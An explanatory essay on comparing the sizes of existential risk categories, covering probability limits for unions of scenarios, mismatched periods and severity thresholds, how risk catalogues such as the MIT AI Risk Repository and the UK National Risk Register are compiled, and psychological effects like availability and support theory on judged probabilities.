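# How to compare the sizes of existential risk categories

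## What it means for one category of risk to be larger than another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers usually group these risks by cause, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and artificial intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of each in *The Precipice* (2020), and forecasting websites publish estimates that change from day to day. Often such figures can't be used directly to rank the categories, because they may refer to different outcomes or periods, or be based on different definitions of the categories.

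A hazard is a thing or process that can cause a catastrophe, such as a pathogen, an arsenal or a large asteroid. A scenario is a specific course of events that leads from a hazard to catastrophe, such as a false alarm followed by a retaliatory missile launch, smoke in the upper atmosphere and several years of failed harvests. A category is a set of scenarios that share a kind of cause. One hazard can be part of many scenarios. For example, the same virus might leak from a laboratory by accident or be stolen from it.

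Definitions of a global catastrophe, a worldwide disaster short of extinction, vary a lot. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 17 and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of humanity, so it was a global catastrophe by the first threshold but not by the second.

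"Existential catastrophe" is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves considers the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and rejects it, partly because humanity will die out some day anyway. Bostrom's widely used definition covers *premature* extinction and also the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development.

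### Probability for events that happen at most once

For dice or road accidents, a probability can be a frequency, found by counting cases and dividing. Human extinction has no cases to count, so most probabilities in this field are degrees of belief, which express how strongly a person expects something, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, treat both kinds of probability as legitimate and observe that degrees of belief dominate the study of existential risk, while frequencies are more common in public health.

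Someone who holds a degree of belief has to give reasons that other people can challenge, and has to revise it by a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. Their probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. For example, someone who gives a 3% probability to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 cannot give 2% to a nuclear or pandemic catastrophe by then.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another thing happens:

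P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has several questions of this form. In June 2026, the 468 forecasters on one question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurs, an AI failure will be the cause. That figure is only AI's share of the total risk. The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI would be 5% if the overall chance of a global catastrophe were 20%, but 0.5% if the overall chance were 2%.

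Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p / (1 − p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The difference between odds and probability hardly matters for very small risks, but it does for larger ones. Doubling the odds of a 50% event, for example, raises its probability to 67%, not 100%.

### The size of a category

The size of a category is the probability that at least one of its scenarios causes the stated outcome within the stated period. In probability theory "at least one of these" is a union, and its probability has simple limits:

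largest single P(Sᵢ) ≤ P(S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ) ≤ P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ)

The left side holds because a category can't be less likely than any scenario in it. The right side holds because adding the scenarios' probabilities counts every future in which at least one of them occurs, and double-counts any future in which two occur.

If a category contains twenty scenarios, each with a probability of 0.01%, its size is between 0.01% and 0.2%. A category of only two scenarios, at 1% each, has a size between 1% and 2%. Even on the assumptions that most favour the longer list, the shorter one is five times as large. The longer list would need at least a hundred scenarios at 0.01% to match the shorter one's minimum size.

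Where a category's probability falls between the limits depends on how much its scenarios overlap. If no two scenarios can both happen, it equals the sum of their probabilities. If the less likely scenarios happen only if the most likely one does, it equals the largest single probability. If the scenarios are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the chances of the others, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n scenarios of equal probability p. This gives 0.1998% for the twenty scenarios and 1.99% for the two. Both results are close to the sums, which is always true of independent scenarios when the sum is small.

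The lower limit holds even if the list of scenarios is incomplete, because one known scenario at 1% means the whole category is at least 1%. But the category's actual risk could exceed the upper limit, which covers only the listed scenarios and leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

A set of real forecasts shows what the limits are good for. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects Metaculus predictions for the period to 2100, weighted by the forecasters' track records. "Catastrophe" there means a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years or less, extinction included. "Near extinction" requires that fall and also one of at least 95% within 25 years. These are the values from September 2023:

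| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | no forecast |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geo-engineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The catastrophe column adds up to 12.70% and its largest entry is 6.16%, so the chance of a catastrophe from any of these causes must be between those two values. If the causes are independent, it is about 12.2%. The post's text also assumes independence, but it gives roughly 17% for catastrophe and roughly 1.9% for near extinction. Neither figure can come from this table, because 17% is more than all the rows together and 1.9% is less than the near-extinction entry for AI alone. Readers can catch this small error without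 knowing anything about AI or nuclear weapons. Presumably the author updated the table but not the text.

A commenter on the post notes that its categories can overlap, because the questions cover any catastrophe by 2100, not just the first. A nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count. The post acknowledges that independence is probably the wrong assumption, since some catastrophes could make others worse. If catastrophes tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than independence implies for the same row values, because more of the probability falls on futures with two.

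### Period and policy

The sizes of two risk categories can be compared only if both are measured using the same outcome, period, background assumptions about policy, and rule for classifying scenarios with several causes.

Comparing risks over different periods can lead to large errors. A constant risk of 0.1% a year grows to about 9.5% over a century, so a category with an annual figure will look almost a hundred times too small beside one with a figure for the century. A smaller mismatch may be harmless. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord's numbers cover the next 100 years and that he offers them only as orders of magnitude, so the gap between his end date and the year 2100 matters very little.

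Even when everyone uses the same units, the ranking can also depend on the time period, so a comparison needs to specify one. Suppose one category has a 3% chance over the century, spread evenly, and another has a 2% chance that falls almost entirely in the next twenty years. The first is larger over the century, but over the next twenty years its chance is only about 0.6%, compared with nearly 2% for the second.

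Policy is harder to hold fixed. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when the assessor estimated it. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, but they acknowledge that economic development could increase risk by making global systems more fragile. A forecaster who is asked only what will happen instead takes into account the treaties and laws they expect.

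Estimates made under the two conventions can't be compared directly. If a category's risk is 2% under present policy, and a forecaster sees an even chance that governments will act and halve it, the forecast is 1.5%. That forecast would rank the category below another estimated at 1.7% under present policy, even though the first is larger when present policy is assumed for both. Climate researchers partly avoid this problem by giving separate estimates for different emission paths, but few other categories have anything similar.

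### Scenarios with several causes

Beard and colleagues argue that a global catastrophe tends to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to take adequate steps against it. They therefore doubt that each catastrophe has the single cause its category heading suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives several examples of causes that interact. AI could speed up bioscience beyond people's ability to govern it, or contribute to military escalation. Climate change could make other threats worse. He thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with later threats.

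So where does a pandemic go if its makers designed the pathogen with AI? On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a question on a site where people bet on future events, one commenter thought this the likeliest way for the event to come about, and then asked whether it would even count. It's a fair question, and the answer can decide a ranking. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that over some period

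- AI causes a catastrophe without any pathogen: 0.5%
- somebody causes an engineered pandemic without AI: 0.7%
- somebody causes a pandemic with a pathogen designed by means of AI: 0.4%

and suppose, for simplicity, that at most one of these can happen. The total is 1.6% whatever anyone calls the parts.

| Rule for the pandemic designed with AI | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Goes under whatever kills people | 0.5% | 1.1% |
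| Goes under the technology that made it possible | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Goes half to each | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Counts in full under both | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Engineered pandemics are more than twice as large as AI under the rule in the top row, but AI is larger under the rule in the next row. The ranking changes even though beliefs about each event stay the same.

Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* has a written rule of this kind. A disaster that AI sets off "resolves equally to AI + primary source of human cost", provided that source is on the list. This is a sensible way to settle bets, but it makes a category's number a share of the credit rather than the probability of an event. Counting the scenario in full under both headings keeps each number a true probability, but then the numbers add up to 2.0% when the real total is 1.6%.

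The choice of rule depends on who will use the estimate. An agency that screens orders for synthetic DNA might stop a dangerous pathogen whether or not AI helped to design it, so it has good reason to count both kinds of pandemic. A regulator of AI models has equally good reason to count the pandemics that involve AI. Both can be right, as long as nobody adds their figures together, which would count some pandemics twice, or takes the difference between the figures as evidence of which risk is larger.

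A nuclear war that starts during a climate crisis is harder to classify, because examining the war wouldn't settle whether the climate caused it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a severe climate crisis has a 40% chance of happening, and that the chance of nuclear war is 1% without it and 1.5% with it. The probability of a war that begins during a crisis is then 0.6%. The crisis adds only a third of that, 0.2%, since the other 0.4% would have been there anyway. Counting every war that starts during a crisis therefore makes climate's share of nuclear war risk three times as large as counting only the risk the crisis added.

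### Severity is part of the probability

The last thing to specify is the outcome. Beard and colleagues describe the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and they set out to study only the probability. They acknowledge that the published estimates they collected don't all refer to the same severity. Some are for extinction, some are for a lesser catastrophe or a collapse of civilisation, and some don't specify a severity.

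Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the two cannot come apart so cleanly. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event above some minimum severity. Beard and colleagues put the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies put it at extinction. Wherever it lies, the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds it, so anyone who estimates that probability has to study severity as well. For a single kind of event the calculation has two factors:

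P(existential catastrophe) = P(the event happens) × P(severity ≥ threshold, given that it happens)

For nuclear war, the left factor depends on crises, false alarms and decisions to launch. The right factor depends on soot, harvests and what survivors manage to do, which calls for different experts. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how widely those experts can disagree. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, whereas Reisner and colleagues (2019) predict that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of war and still disagree about the size of the category. The threshold matters too, since 5 billion deaths would far exceed 10% of the world's population but fall well short of 95%.

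The Metaculus table shows how much the threshold matters. Dividing each near-extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe leads to near extinction, which is about 55% for AI, 5% for biotechnology and 2% for nuclear war. AI risk is therefore roughly twice as large as nuclear risk at the 10% threshold, but more than fifty times as large at near extinction. Nuclear war and biotechnology also swap places, although their near-extinction figures, 0.06% and 0.07%, are far too close for that order to be reliable. An essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes a similar judgement without precise figures. Its author thinks outright extinction is much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every risk he knows of, except possibly advanced AI.

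The right-hand factor can be very uncertain. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) also has a question that addresses it directly: whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95% or more. In December 2024 the community's answer was 45%, not far from the 55% that the table implies, but the displayed range ran from 13% to 86%. Moving from the low end of that range to the high end makes the AI category more than six times as large, with no change in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

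The threshold for extinction is clear, but for some outcomes, such as an unrecoverable collapse, it is uncertain. Nobody knows whether humanity could rebuild after losing 90% of its people, or 99%, and a second disaster during the recovery might make an otherwise recoverable loss permanent. An estimate therefore has to include probabilities for different thresholds as well as for different severities.

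The threshold is also not always a matter of fact. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a reply to Baum, raises the concern that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative, meaning that they may express a value judgement or merely describe. Bostrom's definition expresses a value judgement because it refers to "desirable" future development. Two people could agree completely on how a permanent world dictatorship would come about, how likely it is and how its subjects would live, but disagree on whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

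## How scenario lists and risk maps are made, and what their length reflects

People who compile lists of catastrophes mostly want to miss as little as possible, and are rarely trying to measure the size of a category. To make a scenario catalogue, meaning any list, map, register or taxonomy of risks, they usually collect candidates, screen out those that don't qualify, merge duplicates and group the rest under headings. Each step changes how many entries end up under a heading, often for reasons unrelated to probability.

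### Where the entries come from

One way to start a list of risks is to write down everything that comes to mind. Alexey Turchin, who draws large charts of existential risks, reached about 100 items this way, and admits in *A map typology of human extinction risks* that not all of them are really dangerous. One new candidate came up in a 2008 conversation with a geologist, an old family friend. They were discussing a hypothetical probe that would melt its way down to the Earth's core. Milan Ćirković had argued that the channel behind it could let gas out of the core and kill all life on Earth. The geologist mentioned that his own institute had designed a simpler and cheaper version, powered by a nuclear reactor. Turchin reasoned that if someone outside the field knew of a new way to destroy humanity without fully recognising it as one, scientists in other fields must know of many more. He's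 probably right, but that also means his list depends on which scientists he happens to know.

Turchin asked readers to send in risks he had missed. He had offered prizes for a map of ways to prevent catastrophes, but he offered none this time because he didn't want people to get too creative.

A literature search relies less on one person's memory. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of AI risks at MIT, which the team has kept expanding since. The team searched for documents that classify the risks of AI and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 and then stopped, because their software predicted that the rest would add little. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, and the team extracted 1,725 entries from the resulting 74 documents. They excluded documents that were not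 in English and documents about only one category of risk. Because of the second rule, a large specialist literature on, say, AI and bioweapons would not directly add to the count.

Compilers can also start from a long list and shorten it by surveying experts. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) had published a list of 302 hazards, from flash floods to pesticides. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists about which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses, dropped every hazard that fewer than five people had answered about, and kept the ten with the highest agreement. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) for flash floods. Counting yes votes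 would have ranked floods above war, which is a good reason to use the percentage. But the percentage only measures how many experts think escalation is possible, so a hazard could score 100% even if they all thought it would almost certainly never escalate.

The UK government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the government's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials consult experts in government, universities and industry to identify risks, and a department or other public body then takes responsibility for each risk and assesses it. An internal description of the process, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, gives grounds for leaving a risk out, including that its description is too specific to assess fully or that there isn't enough evidence. Neither ground means that the risk is small, and the evidence requirement is especially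 hard to meet for catastrophes that have never happened.

### What counts as one entry

Each entry in Turchin's map is supposed to be a way for humanity to die out. One reader objected that the map also listed resource depletion and fascism, which wouldn't cause extinction by themselves, and Turchin agreed to move such entries to a separate line of "second level risks". An entry in the UN list is a hazard, and an entry in the UK register is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes.

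The MIT team counts every category or subcategory that it finds in a document, so "Privacy risks" and one kind of privacy risk, "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", are separate entries. The total of 1,725 includes 87 entries that the team discarded during classification because they didn't fit its definition of a risk, such as a heading that read "Governance - Regulation". Many entries also repeat each other, since more than three quarters of the documents discuss failures of AI system safety. The team deals with this repetition by grouping the entries into 24 subdomains and seven domains, so the same material can be presented as a list of seven, 24 or 1,725 items.

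Grouping risks can add entries to a list as well as organize them. Turchin sorted risks by mechanism and by the historical period in which they could happen. He compared the result to a periodic table because he hoped it would help predict new risks. Anyone who sees such a grid will try to fill the empty cells, so a finer grid will probably produce a longer list.

Two of the four catalogues don't rank their entries. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, and Stauffer and colleagues warn that the order of their ten hazards has no meaning. Turchin grades his risks as main, possible or hypothetical. His map also had probabilities for 2030 and 2050, but when a reader asked about them, he called the numbers "more or less arbitrary". He had picked them to show that the risks are high and growing and that they total around 50%, in line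 with earlier estimates.

Only the UK register has a real ranking. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. These scores are useful for civil defence, but they can't be used to rank existential risks. The likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts. The top impact score has no upper limit, so it doesn't distinguish a national disaster from extinction, and the procedure excludes the extremes where most existential risk would be. Officials also assess long-running problems such as climate change and the effects of AI in a separate document, so you would learn little about either by counting entries in the register.

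### Why some headings have more entries

The most obvious reason is that compilers split some subjects more finely than others. Here is the UN list by type of hazard, with the number of each type that made the final ten:

| Type of hazard | On the list | In the final ten |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 88 | 3 |
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | 0 |
| Technological | 53 | 4 |
| Geological | 35 | 1 |
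| Chemical | 25 | 0 |
| Environmental | 24 | 0 |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | 0 |
| Societal | 8 | 2 |

A quarter of the societal hazards were selected, compared with about 3% of the biological ones and none of the sixty weather and water hazards. The final ten aren't a clean measure of risk either. They include harmful algal blooms but no asteroids, and "nuclear agents and nuclear winter", "radiation agents" and "international armed conflict" overlap a great deal. AI and climate change weren't on the original list, so respondents had to raise them themselves. The UNDRR and ISC's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) announced that the two bodies had published a new edition in June 2025, with 282 hazards. The list is about 7% shorter than before, but that doesn't mean the world is 7% safer.

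Other lists are just as uneven. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes one by Tähtinen and colleagues (2024), who identified 153 possible crises from 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Their 31 technological crises include both uncontrolled AI and lack of access to broadband. The UK register has three entries for flooding (from the sea, rivers and surface water) but only one for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Separately, splitting a category can change the probability people give it.

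A list's length also depends on how many people write about its subject. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported over 700 risks in the MIT database at its launch. The database has more than doubled since, largely because the team added more documents. One update, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine documents and about 200 entries. Of the 74 documents now in the database, 93% came out after 2020. AI may well have become more dangerous in that time, but the added documents would have raised the count anyway.

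An institution's specialities can also affect which risks it mentions. *What could go wrong?* reports that Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI and synthetic biology got little or no attention. The UN already has bodies that work on nuclear disarmament and produce documents about it. A compiler can also bias a list toward neglected risks. Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) asked 32 scientists for global issues that were getting too little attention, and cut the 96 suggestions to 15. The final list included artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons systems but not nuclear war itself, presumably because it is already well known.

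Recent events also add entries. The UK register had 89 risks in January 2025, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), and has 95 in the 2026 edition, including eight linked scenarios. One of the new entries is "digital resilience failure", which officials added after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Learning from the outage is reasonable, but such a failure was also possible in 2023, when a count of the entries would not have included it.

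### The availability heuristic

Some risks are easier to think of than others. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event likely or frequent if examples of it come to mind easily. This usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse, because words that start with R are much easier to recall.

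*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of different causes of death, which can be checked against public health statistics. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), by three of the same researchers, later summarised the work. The study covered 41 causes of death, and its participants were college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. In one version, the researchers told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other 40 causes. In another, they presented two causes at a time and asked which killed more people, and how many times more.

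People did fairly well overall. They generally knew which causes were very common and which were very rare. But they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones, and some of their mistakes were large:

- They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.
- They thought homicide was about as frequent as death from stroke, when strokes killed about 11 times as many.
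- They greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and pregnancy.

The causes of death that people overestimated tended to be dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that telling people to avoid these biases didn't help. People could also be very sure of wrong answers. In a follow-up experiment, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 in favor of the false claim that homicides were more frequent than suicides.

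Combs and Slovic then looked at two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. The number of deaths they reported correlated closely with people's estimates, at 0.89 and 0.85 with the true death rates held constant, where 1 would be a perfect match. The coverage may have caused the errors in people's estimates, but Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers might also cover what their readers already think is important.

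Pachur challenges the conclusion about dramatic causes in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*. As the subtitle suggests, he agrees that media coverage is lopsided but not that people's judgements are. Hakes describes later analyses in which people's beliefs about a cause of death depended strongly on how many years of life it takes and how relevant it is to their own age group, so vividness isn't the only influence. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked about the same dangers in four formally equivalent ways. The numbers people gave varied enormously, but the order in which they put the dangers barely changed and was fairly close to the statistics, so such judgements may still be useful for ranking.

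It is unclear how much the findings on availability apply to existential risk, because people who rank causes of death have seen or read about thousands of deaths, while nobody has seen an extinction. Yudkowsky thinks this could make people underestimate extinction risks in general. He cites research on flood plains, where residents tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. So availability could make a category seem larger if it resembles a recent disaster or a famous film, and smaller if it resembles nothing anyone has experienced.

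### What people name without a list

When pollsters ask people to name extinction risks from memory, a risk has to come to mind before anyone can judge it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the answers with the help of a language model, checked them by hand and weighted them to represent the adult population. They compare the results with a YouGov poll from 2023, in which people chose up to three causes from a list:

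| Cause | From memory, 2024 | From a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| Artificial intelligence | 9% | 17% |

Most of the figures from memory are higher, probably in part because nearly everyone named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. The figure for AI is lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may worry that writing it down would look silly. The figure for nuclear war is also lower, possibly because "war" without any mention of nuclear weapons had its own category in the 2024 survey. When the researchers combined all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction, the figure was 75%, compared with 65% for all environmental causes. Whether climate change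 or war ranks first therefore depends on how the answers are grouped.

In a series of American surveys that asked participants to name three possible causes of extinction from memory, the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. With 300 participants a round, the step from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be explained that way.

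AI appears in someone's answer only if the person thinks of it and ranks it among the top three, so the rise could mean that more people thought of AI or that more people judged it dangerous after thinking about it. Suppose that at first 14% of people think of AI and half of those put it in their top three, which gives 7%. If the share who think of it grows to 48% and half of them still put it in their top three, the result is 24%, although nobody who had considered the risk has changed their mind about it. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by asking one group to name risks from memory and another to choose from a list, and repeating this every year. If only the figure from memory went up, the likely cause would be that more people were thinking of AI.

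A rise in both figures still wouldn't show whether the risk had grown, because news coverage can change people's judgements as well as their memories. More capable AI systems could also raise the risk while getting more coverage, and then both would add to the mentions. And since people can give only three answers, AI can gain mentions because they stop thinking of something else. Elsey and Moss raise this possibility for Reform party voters, who were the most likely to mention AI and much less likely than others to mention climate change.

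The share of people who name a risk also doesn't measure how probable they think it is, because someone can give extinction from AI a 15% chance and still leave AI off a list of three risks. A 15% chance was roughly the median answer in an earlier American survey by the same organisation, which asked directly about extinction from AI by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%.

### When a long list is evidence

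People who make risk catalogues can fairly say that they never meant the lists to measure probability. Neil Thompson, one of the creators of the MIT database, calls it a checklist in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, and says that the team wants to notice when everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance. For that purpose, a trivial entry wastes only a few minutes of reading, but an omitted risk could be a disaster. The UK Government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and planners need a broad list to find those shared consequences.

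Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, an error that a list can correct. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 52%. Someone who considers only the most prominent route to a catastrophe will miss most of that probability, and a list of the other routes makes the omission obvious.

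A longer list can be some evidence of a larger category, but only if its entries are separate routes, not the same route under several names, and are about as probable as the entries on the other list. The compilers of both lists also need to have searched equally hard and split their material equally finely. The UN list doesn't meet the last of these conditions, and the MIT database doesn't meet the first.

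Adding routes to a category may barely increase its size if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a category has twenty routes to catastrophe, all requiring a technology that has a 2% chance of being built. If it is built, each route has a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others. This makes the size of the category about 1.8%. Another twenty such routes would raise it to just under 2%, and no number of routes could take it above 2%. If each route had the same overall probability of 0.2% but didn't depend on the technology or on the other routes, twenty would give 3.9%, and forty would nearly double that to 7.7%.

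A long list is stronger evidence that a category is large when such a list would be unlikely for a small category. Suppose you think a category is equally likely to be large or small. If a list this long had an 80% chance of existing for a large category and a 40% chance for a small one, seeing it should raise your probability of "large" from 50% to 67%. But if hundreds of researchers are working on the subject, a long list is likely either way. With chances of 90% and 80%, the same list should raise your probability only to 53%.

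Agreement between lists should be discounted in the same way. *What could go wrong?* describes a review by Sepasspour (2023) of 31 books and seven reports on global catastrophic risk. The risks they mention most often are AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. This agreement is weaker evidence than 38 independent lists would provide, because people who write books about global catastrophes tend to have read the earlier ones.

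## How dividing a category changes the probability people give it

Dividing a category into parts can greatly change the probability people give it, even though the actual probability stays the same. The chance of a nuclear war, for example, is the same whether a questionnaire has one line for it or separate lines for accidental launches, escalating crises and deliberate attacks. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly by asking about ordinary events such as car trouble and illness.

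### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with each main type of cause on its own branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people fault trees for a car that won't start, each with four to eight branches. One tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from the causes on each branch.

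Other students got a "pruned" tree, from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. To be consistent, they should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
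| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw the full tree gave the starting, ignition and mischief branches a total of 39 percentage points. When those branches were left out, "all other problems" gained only about 6 points. Nearly all the rest went to the battery, fuel system and engine, each of which rose by more than half. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches missing also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all, so leaving out causes can make an entire category look smaller.

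The researchers repeated the experiment with 29 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but 44.1% would have matched the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a bit harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only about 16%. But the groups of mechanics were very small, and even they left more than half of the missing share out of "all other problems".

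Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch of the tree into two, and people then judged that cause to be more important. Adding detail to all or some of the branches had small effects. This suggests that in a list of risks, splitting a subject into two headings changes people's judgments more than adding detail under one.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people fail to move the missing share: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, people don't think of the missing causes. Under ambiguity, they think of them but file them under a remaining branch, for example by counting a bad starter cable as a battery problem. Under credibility, they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the task was and, to isolate availability, separately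 observed which causes people came up with by themselves. The explanation matters in practice because reminders would help people who forget causes but not people who misfile them, who would need clearer definitions.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, then the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

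P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the focal hypothesis, the one in question, and B is the alternative. Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the ways it could come true. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the theory's assumption about this for a description A that covers the same ground as A₁ and A₂:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

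The left side means that naming the parts raises the support or leaves it unchanged, because the list reminds people of possibilities or draws attention to them. The right side means that when people judge each part separately, the total support is at least as high as when they judge the listed parts together. Judgments are called subadditive when the parts add up to more than the whole.

Here is how this could affect a comparison of two risks. Suppose someone accepts that either an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war will cause the next global catastrophe, and has to say how likely each is. The support values are invented:

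| How the question presents the categories | Support for pandemics | Support for nuclear war | Judged probability of pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Pandemics as a list of five routes, judged together | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| Pandemics as five routes, judged one by one | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| Nuclear war as five routes, judged one by one | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Both as five routes, judged one by one | 35 | 35 | 50% |

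Dividing only pandemics into five parts makes them look 75% larger than nuclear war, and dividing only nuclear war into five parts reverses the result, even though the person judging them has learned nothing new about either risk except how it was described.

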